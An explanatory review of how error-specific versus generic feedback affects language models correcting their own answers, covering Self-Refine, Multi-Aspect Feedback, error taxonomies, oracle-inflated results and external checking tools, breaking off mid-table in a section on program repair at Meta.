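# Error-Specific and Generic Feedback for Correcting Language Models

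## What is feedback to a language model, and in what ways can it be specific?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to write answers to questions and instructions. Those answers often contain mistakes, such as an incorrect sum, code that crashes, or a claim in a summary that isn't in the original. Feedback is information about an answer, given to a model so that it can write a better one. It can be just the word "wrong", or it can quote the faulty line, explain the error and give a correction. It is hard to tell whether the extra detail is worth the effort, partly because researchers use the word "specific" for several different properties of feedback.

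### The correction loop

A generator, G, reads an input x, such as a question, and writes an answer y. A checker, C, inspects the answer and returns feedback f. A refiner, R, often the same model as the generator, reads all of this and writes a revised answer y′:

y = G(x),  f = C(x, y),  y′ = R(x, y, f)

The revised answer then replaces y, and the loop repeats until a stopping rule ends it, for example after a fixed number of rounds or when the checker has nothing left to report. Pan, Saxon and colleagues, in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, liken the three parts to a patient, a doctor and a treatment. The checker, which is the doctor in this comparison, can be a prompted model, a trained model, a person or a program. A checker that is not a language model, such as an interpreter, a test suite or a search engine, is an external tool.

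One model can also play all three parts. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set up the best-known version with three prompts and no extra training. The first prompt asks for an answer. The second shows the model its own answer, along with a few examples of good comments, and asks for a comment. The third asks for a rewrite and includes every earlier draft and comment, so that after round t the model M produces

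yₜ₊₁ = M(p, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

where p is the text of the rewriting prompt. The history is there to keep the model from repeating old mistakes. The loop ends after a set number of rounds (at most four in their experiments) or when the comment contains a stop signal, such as a score. The last draft is the output.

Self-Refine is the standard example of generic feedback, also called a holistic critique. Feedback is generic in this sense when one source comments on the answer as a whole, with no list of error types to look for. The comments themselves can be precise or vague. Madaan and colleagues describe their feedback as specific, by which they mean that a comment should point to a phrase in the answer and propose a change to it. For example, their model's feedback on a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop was that the loop was slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be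 better.

The wording of the feedback prompt also matters. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) ran Self-Refine with prompts stripped of task-specific information, on the grounds that such information can artificially inflate performance. In one Self-Refine task, for example, which asks for a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, put the fuller instructions in the first prompt. First answers then scored 81.8, compared with 61.1 for the original procedure after seven model calls in their rerun. Adding self-correction to the improved prompt lowered the score to 75.1. At least some of the apparent benefit of feedback therefore came from clearer instructions.

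### One wrong answer, five kinds of feedback

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took school arithmetic problems and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one example from their prompts, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more apples than Elsa, and Liz has 4 peaches. How many apples do they have together? Anna has 7, so the answer is 12. Suppose a model writes this instead:

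1. Anna has 5 + 2 = 7 apples.
2. Liz has 4.
3. Together they have 5 + 7 + 4 = 16 apples.

Such mistakes were common in the models of the time. Of the problems that a given prompting method solved in their original form, at most 18% were solved consistently across all types of irrelevant sentence. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, still found significant sensitivity to irrelevant context in later models, using a synthetic benchmark with controlled distractors.

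A checker could answer the wrong solution in any of these ways:

| Kind of feedback | What the refiner reads | What the refiner must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | The answer is wrong. | Everything else |
| Generic critique | The steps are clear, but the total looks too high. Read the question again. | Which step is at fault, and why |
| Error-specific comment | Redundant information: the question is about apples, so the peaches play no part in it. | Where the peaches entered the sum, and the new total |
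| Location only | There is an error in step 3. | What the error is |
| Fix | Replace step 3 with 5 + 7 = 12. | Nothing |

Feedback can thus specify a verdict, a location, an error type, an explanation or a proposed fix, and most real comments combine several of these. The error-specific comment in the table names the error type and explains it. It also reveals the location to any reader who can find the number 4, while the fix reveals the answer. An experiment that compares "specific" with "vague" feedback may therefore be measuring the benefit of being told where the error is, or of being given the answer.

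Feedback can include some of these ingredients without the others. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical message, "Step 3 has an error; try dividing by 2, not 4", which includes the error's place and a fix but not its type or a reason. Evaluators of machine translation have long recorded the ingredients separately. Under the annotation guidelines in *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), an annotator highlights the faulty stretch of text, then picks a category and a severity for it.

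Each part of the feedback can also be wrong on its own. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which Self-Refine failed to improve a program or a math solution. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. The refiner mishandled good feedback in only 6%. The sample is small and the models date from 2023, but the result suggests that detail has a drawback, since a longer comment contains more claims that can be false than a bare verdict does.

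### Lists of error types

An error type is a named category of mistake, and an error taxonomy is a list of these types with definitions. Much of the work on reasoning borrows from *ROSCOE*, in which Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) read step-by-step explanations written by GPT-3 and other models and sorted the errors by hand. They wanted to score reasoning, not repair it. Their nine error types follow, with examples shortened or adapted from theirs.

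| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Faulty or unconventional grammar | A man who chews gum "lasts 30 days" |
| Factuality | A detail does not match the problem | Anakin's ten fish become Locsin's |
| Hallucination | Information absent from the problem, and irrelevant or wrong | Two vegetarian meals contain 2 ounces of meat |
| Redundancy | Information that the question does not need, even if true | A rule that plays no part in the proof |
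| Repetition | A step restates an earlier one | The same 120 pieces of gum, announced twice |
| Missing step | The answer depends on a step that is not there | Legs counted, but never grouped into pairs |
| Coherency | Steps contradict each other | All the graphite is inside the reactor; some is outside |
| Commonsense | A gap in general knowledge | How many inches make a foot |
| Arithmetic | An error in calculation | 20 × 20 = 40 |

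Liz's peaches belong under redundancy. They appear in the problem, so they are not a hallucination, and 5 + 7 + 4 is 16, so checking the sum with a calculator would not reveal an error. An annotator could still argue for factuality because step 3 treats the peaches as apples, and the definitions do not quite rule that out.

Lists for computer code have firmer edges, because compilers already sort errors. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 faulty programs written by seven models. Some of their types stop a program from compiling:

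- undeclared variable: the program uses a variable that it never defined;
- missing import: the program calls on a package that it never loaded;
- incompatible parameter types: a function expects one kind of value and receives another.

Other errors, such as division by zero or reading past the end of a list ("out of bounds"), appear only when the program runs. Even for compilation and runtime errors, two experts did not always agree on the labels. The overlap between their labels for compilation errors was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. For runtime errors, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.62.

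The type of an error can predict how hard it will be to repair. After feedback from testing, the models in that study fully repaired 12% to 15% of cases for six of the ten main compilation error types, but only 5% for undeclared variables. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the gap to the repairs themselves, since adding an import takes one line, while fixing an undeclared variable requires the model to work out how the rest of the program uses it. They excluded programs that run but print the wrong result, because classifying those errors requires judging what the program should have done. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) includes them as "functional bugs", one of six much broader categories. Taxonomies tend to be coarser when no tool supplies the labels.

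Translation has a mature system for classifying errors, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). *Human Evaluation of English–Irish Transformer-Based NMT* (2024) uses a version in which accuracy errors include addition (content that the source lacks), omission (source content that the translation lacks) and mistranslation. Spelling, punctuation and grammar errors fall under fluency.

### Who checks, and how many

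Feedback also varies in source and format, regardless of how much it contains. Pan and colleagues separate self-feedback, which the generator gives on its own work, from external feedback, which comes from other models, tools or reference works. They treat format separately, since a checker can return a sentence or only a number. A reward model returns a number that is used to train another model towards higher scores. The sources fail in different ways. Self-critique suffers when the critic shares the generator's blind spots, according to Tayal and colleagues. A tool's report may be accurate, but the model may still misidentify the cause of the error.

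Feedback can also come from one checker or from several that divide the work. *MAF* (Nathani, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed multi-aspect feedback, in which each checker covers a different error type or quality. Using more checkers doesn't necessarily make feedback more detailed. A compiler is a single checker whose message usually names an error type and a line, while five copies of a model voting "right" or "wrong" produce only a verdict. When a system with many external checkers and comments that name the error type beats one with a single self-critique, at least three differences could explain the result: the number of checkers, their independence from the model being corrected, and the detail in their comments.

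### Checkers that err, and checkers that cannot

A checker can report an error that is not there (a false alarm) or pass a real one (a missed error). The literature uses "false positive" for both. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary for translation evaluation, uses it for a reported error that turns out not to be one. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) uses it for a faulty plan that the checker accepted. The model in that study accepted 38 of 45 faulty plans.

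False alarms are harmful because they lead the refiner to try to fix a correct answer. When further revision makes a good answer worse, this is called over-refinement. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 color the points of a graph so that no two connected points had the same color, and then check its own colorings. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings. Its accuracy was 2% with the self-checking loop, compared with 16% for its first answers alone.

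A sound verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects every incorrect one. A few lines of code can verify a graph coloring, since the program only has to compare the colors at the two ends of each connection. Stechly and colleagues used an algebra library to check arithmetic puzzles and a plan validator called VAL for planning problems. Most questions people ask language models have no such verifier.

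When a verifier is available, a very simple alternative to feedback is resampling, which means asking the same question again, with no comment on earlier attempts, and keeping an answer that passes the check. With up to 15 tries per graph, resampling raised GPT-4's success rate from 16% to 40%. If a feedback method relies on a verifier, its gains should be credited to the comments only if it beats resampling with the same amount of computation.

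In the oracle setting, refinement stops as soon as the model's answer matches the known correct one. This inflates results, because correct answers are protected from revision while wrong ones get more attempts. Huang and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-3.5. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% when the known answers determined when to stop, but fell to 74.7% after two rounds of correction when the model had to decide for itself. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the oracle but fell to 41.8% without it. The oracle inflates multiple-choice results further because each "wrong" rules out one of a few options.

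Those models are now outdated, and failure to self-correct without an oracle is less widespread. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that newer models are increasingly capable of genuine self-correction, with consistent gains for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Better models do not remove the inflation, though, because it comes from the design of the experiment. *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of problems that ask for a mathematical construction, gave OpenAI's o3-mini detailed comments from the benchmark's own answer-checking programs. Accuracy rose to 66.94%, from 60.54% with feedback from the answer parser alone. The paper treats the higher figure as an upper bound and calls such access unrealistic. The programs revealed both that an answer was wrong and what was wrong with it, so the result does not show how much of the 6.4-point gain came from each.

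## What is the case for a separate checker for each kind of error, and what did the first test show?

In 2023 Nathani and colleagues built Multi-Aspect Feedback (MAF) to test whether generic critiques limit correction and whether a set of narrow checkers does better. To their knowledge, nobody had yet separated feedback by error type in a loop that revises answers. They reported relative gains of up to 20% in mathematical reasoning and 18% in logic, both in the oracle setting. Without the oracle, MAF beat Self-Refine by 0.4 to 4.2 points in six of eight comparisons and lost one. It won the remaining comparison by 22.4 points because Self-Refine changed so many correct answers to wrong ones.

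### Why split the work?

Madaan and colleagues found that Self-Refine gave no gain on school math problems with GPT-3.5 and a gain of only 0.2 points with ChatGPT and GPT-4. They traced the poor results to the checking step, where ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good for 94% of the problems.

One remedy is to list the errors that the checker should look for. Nathani and colleagues argue that a single long list creates two new problems. Each error type lengthens the prompt, and the models of 2023 could read only a limited amount of text at once and handled long texts poorly. The checker also has to look for many kinds of mistake at once, and they say it then comments well on the first few types and much worse on the rest.

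Separate checkers avoid the long list, and each can be the tool best suited to its type of error. An interpreter can look for syntax errors, a calculator can check sums, and a database of facts can check factual claims. A user can also replace one checker without changing the others. Nathani and colleagues compare this to an architect who asks civil engineers whether a building will stand and sustainability experts whether it is environmentally sound.

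Much of this argument rests on the claim about the long list, but the paper gives no numbers for it. None of its experiments includes a checker with all the error types in one prompt. The baseline, Self-Refine, has one prompt but no list. The dialogue task of Madaan and colleagues provides some indirect evidence, because a single prompt asks for comments and scores on several qualities of a reply. Their error analysis found generic feedback in 30% of cases and incorrect feedback in 25%. That fits the argument, but they didn't test separate prompts for comparison, so the long list may not be the cause.

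Self-Refine's generic critique is also specific in the example that Nathani and colleagues use to illustrate their method, MAF. The task is to prove from a few given facts that New York State gets the most sunlight in June. The model's first attempt never establishes that June is summer in New York. MAF's missing-step checker and Self-Refine both catch this error, and Self-Refine quotes the faulty line and names the missing premise. Self-Refine also objects, reasonably, to another step that used New York's location without needing it. Its revised proof still fails, because the refiner removes the location from the step where the new premise depends on it.

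Structured criticism of individual reasoning steps predates MAF. *REFINER* (2024), which circulated as a preprint before MAF, trained a single critic model to give such feedback, which improved the reasoning of GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT without changing those models. Other researchers had begun to train separate reward models for separate error types. MAF's contribution was to divide the criticism among several checkers while the model is answering, without any training.

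### How MAF works

MAF has ten error types. Eight come from ROSCOE's list of nine (grammar is the one left out), and the other two, programming syntax and variable naming, apply to computer programs. A person chooses which types to check for each task:

| Task | Eager checkers | Lazy checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems | Programming syntax, variable naming | Redundancy, commonsense, missing step |
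| Logical entailment | None | Redundancy, repetition |
| Questions about a passage | None | Hallucination, redundancy, factuality, commonsense, missing step |

Of the twelve entries in the paper's list of checkers, the syntax checker is a Python interpreter and the other eleven are prompted OpenAI models. The experiments therefore barely test the argument for choosing the best tool for each error. The paper's overview diagram includes a calculator, but the list does not.

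Each prompted checker gets a definition of its error type, three worked examples, and an instruction to go through the answer piece by piece and ignore all other errors. At least one example contains no error, which should make false alarms less likely.

"Eager" and "lazy" refer to when the refiner acts on a comment. One round goes as follows:

1. The first eager checker inspects the answer. If it reports an error, the refiner rewrites the answer immediately.
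2. The next eager checker inspects the rewritten answer, and so on until all the eager checkers have had a turn.
3. The lazy checkers all inspect the same version of the answer.
4. A simple rule deletes every comment that reads "looks good" and joins the rest together, each under the name of its error type.
5. The refiner rewrites the answer once, using all the pooled comments. If there are none, the answer stays as it is.

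With eager checkers s₁, …, sₙ and lazy checkers p₁, …, pₘ, a round that starts from answer y is therefore

y ← R(x, y, sⱼ(x, y)) for j = 1, …, n in turn

F = p₁(x, y) + … + pₘ(x, y)

y′ = R(x, y, F)

where the plus signs mean joining text. (The printed pseudocode passes only the last comment to the refiner, which looks like a slip, since the text and the sample prompts pool them all.)

Variable renaming has to come first because other comments refer to variables by name. In one problem from Nathani and colleagues' prompts, twenty dozen cups cost $1,200 less than half a dozen plates at $6,000 each, and the task is to find the price of one cup. The answer is $145, but the faulty program sets a variable called `cup_cost` to the price of a single plate and returns it. The naming checker suggests `cups_total_cost` instead, because the problem gives the cups' total cost. If another checker had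 commented on `cup_cost` in the same batch, the refiner would have had to apply that comment while renaming the variable, and the program might no longer run.

Renaming variables is risky even on its own. The prompt's example of a good rewrite still returns `cup_cost`, a variable that the program no longer defines. A second example starts from almost the same program and repairs it with pooled comments. The commonsense comments correct the number of plates and point out the missing $1,200, while the missing-step comments point out that the program must calculate the total cost of the plates and the cost per cup. The refiner, which is told to change only what the feedback mentions, produces a program that returns 145.

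The checkers comment on every part of an answer, so the "looks good" rule deletes comments on the parts with nothing wrong. The pooled feedback then fits into a shorter prompt, which Nathani and colleagues found less distracting for the refiner. Even so, open models of the time, including LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna, often failed to follow the feedback, and all the reported results come from OpenAI's models.

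### The experiment

Nathani and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) and ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) between April and August 2023, on four sets of problems:

- GSM-IC: 500 problems from the set by Shi and colleagues in which each problem contains one irrelevant sentence, such as the one about Liz's peaches.
- GSM8K: school math problems without the irrelevant sentences.
- EntailmentBank: school science questions with proofs in the form of trees, from *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021). Each step of a tree draws a conclusion that a person would typically draw from the facts below it.
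- DROP: questions about a passage that take several steps to answer, such as how many field goals a football team scored.

For the math problems, the models wrote Python programs, so the computer did the arithmetic. People judged the entailment trees, because a correct tree can look quite different from the reference tree. According to *RLET* (2022), the part of EntailmentBank that MAF used has 187 questions, so one percentage point is about two trees.

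The table gives the percentage of correct answers. MAF ran for two rounds and Self-Refine for up to four, except in the oracle rows, where both ran for up to four.

| Model and method | EntailmentBank | GSM-IC | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 56.1 | 76.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 |
| + Self-Refine | 53.5 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 62.0 |
| + MAF | 54.5 | 77.4 | 69.8 | 66.2 |
| + Self-Refine, oracle | 54.5 | 87.0 | 77.4 | 77.5 |
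| + MAF, oracle | 60.4 | 91.4 | 73.4 | 76.4 |
| ChatGPT, first answer | 60.4 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| + Self-Refine | 65.8 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 45.5 |
| + MAF | 68.4 | 77.8 | 73.2 | 67.9 |
| + Self-Refine, oracle | 67.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 | 73.2 |
| + MAF, oracle | 71.7 | 82.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 |

### Where the 20% and 18% come from

The 20% matches GPT-3.5's rise on GSM-IC from 76.2 to 91.4, and the 18% matches ChatGPT's rise on EntailmentBank from 60.4 to 71.7. Both results use an oracle, and without it the gains shrink to about 2% and 13%. The 20% and 18% are also relative gains, so the 20% is a rise of 15.2 percentage points. The abstract in the conference's online record leaves out the word "relative", which makes the gains look larger.

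Nathani and colleagues justify the oracle by saying they mainly wanted to see whether feedback could improve wrong answers. They also used the oracle for Self-Refine, so the oracle rows compare the two methods fairly. In these rows, MAF scores 4.3 to 5.9 points higher than Self-Refine on EntailmentBank and GSM-IC, but 0.5 to 4.0 points lower on GSM8K and DROP.

The oracle rows also lack a resampling baseline. When Shi and colleagues drew 20 solutions to each GSM-IC problem from Codex, another OpenAI model of the time, at least one was correct for 99.7% of the problems. An oracle could have picked out those correct solutions without any feedback. The MAF result comes from GPT-3.5, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But MAF can use more model calls than drawing 20 samples does, because its algorithm makes up to seven calls per round on a math problem (four checks and three rewrites),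 or up to 28 in four rounds. A score of 91.4% with an oracle is therefore weak evidence that the comments helped more than repeated attempts would have.

Without the oracle, most of the margins over Self-Refine are too small to be good evidence of an improvement. The 0.4-point lead on GSM-IC with GPT-3.5 is two problems out of 500. A score near 77% on 500 problems has a margin of error of almost four points either way. The uncertainty in the difference should be somewhat smaller, since both methods start from the same first answers. But GSM-IC consists of variations on only 100 original problems, so 500 of them provide less information than 500 unrelated problems would.

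Self-Refine's own results vary about as much. With ChatGPT on GSM8K, it gained 0.2 points in Madaan and colleagues' experiments but 2.8 points when Nathani and colleagues reran it. In the rerun, Self-Refine scored higher than MAF, 74.6 to 73.2.

The 22.4-point win on DROP is too large to be noise, but separate checkers may not be the cause. Both methods made ChatGPT's answers worse on DROP, and Self-Refine had twice as many rounds in which to do so. Nathani and colleagues settled on two rounds for MAF because two worked best, and left Self-Refine at its original four. (In model calls, MAF still had the larger budget on math problems: up to 14, compared with eight for Self-Refine.)

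The prompts differ too. Nathani and colleagues wrote their own Self-Refine prompt for DROP, which follows each answer with a statement that there is an error and a question about what it is. ChatGPT's first answer was right about 71% of the time, so that statement was usually false. MAF's prompts just have the model check for errors of a given type. Saying there is an error need not cause false alarms, since the original Self-Refine prompt for math has a similar statement and ChatGPT still replied that most solutions looked good. But a fairer test would have used the same wording for both methods.

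*MARINE* (2025) still cites MAF as an improvement over Self-Refine on several benchmarks. The table supports that description, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the checkers by error type.

### Which checkers mattered?

Nathani and colleagues removed one checker at a time and ran ChatGPT on 100 GSM-IC problems, so each percentage point represents one problem.

| Checkers | Standard | Oracle |
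|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 73 | – |
| All five | 79 | 84 |
| Without variable naming | 79 | 83 |
| Without redundancy | 70 | 80 |
| Without commonsense | 73 | 80 |
| Without missing step | 79 | 84 |
| Variable naming, redundancy and commonsense | 79 | 85 |

Removing the redundancy checker lowered the score most, from 79% to 70%, which is below the score for the first answers. This supports error-specific feedback, but GSM-IC is close to the ideal case for it, because every problem contains an irrelevant sentence and the redundancy checker looks for irrelevant information. In most uses, nobody knows beforehand which error to look for. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that a person has to choose the checkers for each new kind of task.

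A warning in the first prompt might have achieved some of the same benefit. Shi and colleagues told models to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" before they answered. With the same GPT-3.5 model and step-by-step solutions in words, accuracy on GSM-IC rose from 68.4% to 71.3%. For programs written by Codex, it rose from 54.4% to 56.7%. MAF's gain with GPT-3.5, without the oracle, was 1.2 points, though the comparison is rough because the prompts and problem samples differ. MAF's first prompt had no such warning, so the experiment doesn't show how much the redundancy checker would have helped if it had.

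The commonsense checker came second, with a loss of six points when it was removed, but its name is misleading. Its math prompt covers any error in logical reasoning, including mistakes in calculation, step order and assumptions. This makes it closer to a generic critique than to a check for one narrow type of error, so the six-point loss is weak evidence about the value of specific feedback.

Removing the missing-step checker changed nothing. When the naming checker was removed, one fewer problem was solved, and only in the oracle setting. Nathani and colleagues suggest that both checkers might help on other kinds of problem, and that better variable names make programs easier for people to read. They never removed the Python interpreter, because the programs could not run without it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the interpreter, the only real tool, contributed as a checker.

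The test also lacked a control for the number of checks. Removing a specialized checker takes away its instructions and examples, its focus on one error type, and one check of the answer, all at once. Replacing the five specialized checkers with five copies of a generic one would have separated the effect of specificity from the effect of checking more often. Later studies of divided criticism took up this problem.

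A second experiment, also on 100 GSM-IC problems, compared eager and lazy refinement:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, oracle | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| MAF, eager and lazy | 67 | 85 | 78 | 81 |
| Lazy only | 66 | 81 | 69 | 80 |
| Eager only | 66 | 85 | 73 | 80 |

With ChatGPT and no oracle, the mixture beat lazy refinement by nine points and eager refinement by five. The advantage over lazy refinement is consistent with the idea that renaming variables interferes with other comments. With GPT-3.5, all three versions made the answers worse, and their scores differed by a single problem.

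The results are noisy, however, so differences of one to three points in either experiment are best ignored. With ChatGPT, the full version of MAF scored 79% without the oracle and 84% with it in the first experiment, but 78% and 81% in the second. In the first experiment, the rows for MAF without the missing-step checker and MAF with the three best checkers appear to describe the same setup, yet their oracle scores differ by a point. MAF also lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by four points on these 100 problems, after raising it slightly on the 500.

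Mixing lazy and eager refinement has practical advantages, regardless of the scores. Purely lazy refinement can pool more comments than fit in the prompt, while purely eager refinement rewrites the whole answer after each comment, which takes more computation as the number of checkers grows. *ReFeed* (2025) revisits this choice for correcting summaries. Giving feedback on one quality at a time focuses the revision on that quality, but the qualities depend on each other, so the refiner has to balance improvements in one against losses in another.

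### When more revision makes answers worse

The finding from MAF that has held up best may be over-refinement, which Nathani and colleagues present as contrary to earlier work. MAF did about equally well with GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT was generally considered the better model. Nathani and colleagues think this is because the two models had opposite weaknesses as checkers. GPT-3.5 gave better feedback when there was an error to find, but it often reported errors that weren't there. ChatGPT was more cautious and often missed real errors.

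Madaan and colleagues had seen a milder version of the problem in a task of writing an acronym for a given title. Their model scored each acronym on qualities such as pronunciation, spelling and relevance. In one case, four successive drafts had total scores of 11, 17, 12 and 17, as the model improved some qualities and then lost those gains. They therefore kept the highest-scoring draft instead of the last one.

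Separate checkers make it harder to know when to stop. Self-Refine can stop when its one checker finds no errors. In MAF, the missing-step checker may find no missing steps after one round, and then a rewrite prompted by the redundancy checker may delete a step that the solution needed, so it isn't safe to drop any checker while the others are still causing changes. Nathani and colleagues therefore fixed the number of rounds in advance, so easy problems get as many rounds as hard ones. *MAgICoRe* (2024) later tried to avoid this by refining only the problems that appear hard. It uses reward models from outside the loop, including one that scores each step of a solution, and passes those scores to the checker so that its comments can point to the steps most likely to be wrong.

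## Which external tools can detect which errors?

Nathani and colleagues argued for using the tool best suited to finding each kind of error, but the only external tool in MAF was a Python interpreter. Other researchers have tested many more tools, and their results depend heavily on whether the tool can detect the error at hand. Test suites usually help, but precise warnings from an unsuitable tool can help less than simply telling the model that its code is wrong.

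A tool compares an answer with a fixed standard, such as the grammar of a programming language or a list of expected outputs, and detects only errors that break that standard. *Compile to Compress* (2026) gives a formal version of a related point for Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It treats the checker as a function Φ from programs to messages. Different programs can produce the same message, so the message for a program c narrows the possibilities only to the set

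Ψ(c) = {c′ : Φ(c′) = Φ(c)}

A tool cannot detect an error if it gives the same result for the faulty answer and the corrected one. For example, a calculator can check whether a sum is added correctly, but not whether the sum should include Liz's peaches.

### What each tool checks

| Tool and input | What it returns | What it catches | What it misses | Is it sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser or compiler: source code | The broken rule and its line | Syntax errors, undeclared variables, mismatched types | Valid code that does the wrong thing | Only for the rules of the language |
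| Static analyser: source code, which it does not run | Warnings with line numbers | Unused variables, suspicious patterns, poor style | Most wrong results from well-formed code | No |
| Unit tests: a program, with inputs and expected outputs | The failed case, or the trace of a crash | Crashes and wrong outputs on the tested inputs | Errors on all other inputs | Only if the tests are right and cover every case |
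| Calculator or algebra system: an expression or equation | A value, or whether two sides are equal | Arithmetic and algebra errors | A correct calculation of the wrong quantity | For the calculation, apart from rounding and expressions it cannot simplify |
| Search engine: a query | Passages of text | False or outdated facts | Claims that no source covers, faulty reasoning | No |
| Logic solver or proof checker: a formal statement and, for a checker, a proof | A verdict, often with a counterexample or the failed step | Invalid steps and gaps | A formal statement that differs from the intended one | For the formal statement |
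| Plan validator: a plan, with a formal description of the actions and the goal | The action that cannot take place, or the unmet goal | Impossible actions, unmet goals | Any constraint missing from the description | For the description |

Several of these tools give reliable answers, but to a narrower question than the one the user asked. A proof checker will accept a valid proof even if the statement it proves is a mistranslation of the English original. A logic solver can also run out of time and return no verdict.

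Some answers need more than one tool to check. In a case from *TravelEval* (2026), a model planned a trip on a budget of 3,000 yuan and gave the total cost as 2,930, but the items in its list added up to 5,420. A calculator can catch the wrong total, but checking the individual prices requires a price list.

### One faulty program, three checkers

The function below should add up a list of apple counts. It also accepts a list of names because other parts of the program pass one in.

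```python
def total_apples(counts, names):
    """Return the sum of all the counts."""
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(counts) - 1):
        total = total + counts[i]
    return total
```

The loop stops one item early, so the last person's apples never enter the total.

Pylint, a static analyser for Python, warns that the function never uses `names`. The warning is accurate and includes a line number, but it is unrelated to the error. A refiner that responds by deleting `names` makes the code worse, because every call that passes two arguments will crash.

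A unit test calls the function with the counts 5 and 7, and reports that it expected 12 and got 5. This shows that there is an error and hints at its nature, but the refiner still has to find the faulty line. Whether a test detects the error also depends on its inputs. With the counts 5, 7 and 0, the function returns 12 and passes.

A good reviewer explains that the loop skips the last item and suggests `range(len(counts))`, but a poor one might just as confidently recommend a check for empty lists.

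### Precise messages about the wrong thing

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeedbackEval*, compared these kinds of feedback on a larger scale. Their benchmark has 3,914 faulty Python programs for 572 tasks. For the comparison they drew one faulty program per task and gave five models a single attempt to repair it, with one of six kinds of feedback:

- the output of a static analyser such as Pylint (which the paper labels "compiler feedback");
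- the results of the task's unit tests;
- a bare verdict, along the lines of "The code is wrong. Please fix it.";
- comments from a model reviewer that had only the faulty program to go on;
- comments from an "expert" reviewer, a model that also read the correct solution;
- a mixture of the expert's comments, the test results, the static analyser's output and the bare verdict.

The table gives the percentage of programs repaired, averaged over GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5. HumanEval consists of short, self-contained functions, and CoderEval consists of functions from larger projects. The SWE-bench subset contains 178 real bugs that can each be fixed by changing one function.

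| Feedback | HumanEval | CoderEval | SWE-bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 90.7 | 43.7 | 56.4 | 63.6 |
| Expert reviewer | 89.0 | 41.1 | 58.4 | 62.9 |
| Unit tests | 85.9 | 40.4 | 47.6 | 57.9 |
| Bare verdict | 79.6 | 36.1 | 43.5 | 53.1 |
| Static analyser | 81.4 | 31.2 | 34.9 | 49.2 |
| Unaided reviewer | 72.1 | 30.9 | 43.4 | 48.8 |

The static analyser's detailed warnings did worse than the bare verdict by 3.9 points on average, and by 8.6 points on the SWE-bench subset. The likely reason is the same mismatch as in the apple example. Dai and colleagues created many of the faults by swapping an operator, a constant or a method call in a correct program, which often leaves code that a static analyser would not flag. Its warnings then concern something else, and the refiner may use its only attempt on them. On HumanEval the static analyser did slightly better than the bare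 verdict, so its warnings did harm only on the harder programs.

One of the paper's examples shows the mismatch in a real project. A program for verifying digital signatures passed too many arguments to a function. The crash trace from the unit test led to a correct repair. When the static analyser reported unused arguments, the refiner made a partial fix that left the original error in place. When the unaided reviewer gave a long list of suggestions, the refiner added exception handling but did not fix the call.

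The unaided reviewer came last, but this is weaker evidence against model reviewers than it seems, because Dai and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the reviews, a smaller and cheaper model than the ones that received them. The same kind of reviewer came second when it had the correct solution, so the unaided reviewer's comments failed because it lacked knowledge, not because they were written in ordinary language.

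The 63.6% for mixed feedback is a poor guide to what a combination of tools can do, because the mixture includes the expert's comments, which draw on the correct solution. Outside a benchmark, a reviewer rarely has that solution. The other feedback in the mixture added only 0.7 points, and on the SWE-bench subset the mixture did two points worse than the expert alone. Dai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that diverse feedback works best when it fits in the prompt.

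The mixture's lead grew somewhat when the models had three rounds, with new feedback after each. It averaged about 1.3 points overall and 3.9 on CoderEval, where DeepSeek-R1 repaired 67.0% of programs with the mixture and 57.7% with the expert alone. Dai and colleagues ran the three-round experiments only once, so some of this may be noise.

The design favours certain kinds of feedback. Every program was faulty, so the bare verdict that a program was wrong was always correct. The tests that supplied feedback also decided whether a repair had succeeded, so a refiner given their results had some information about how its repair would be judged.

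### Static analysis together with tests

FeedbackEval never combined the tools without the expert, but Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025) did in *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*. They studied an agent that repairs code at Meta after a test fails, and ran it on 123 real failures in 15 programming languages. Every version of the agent started with the error trace from the failed test, but each received different feedback after its edits.

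| Feedback after each edit | Solved in one run | Solved in at least one of five runs | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 46.3% | 6.8 |
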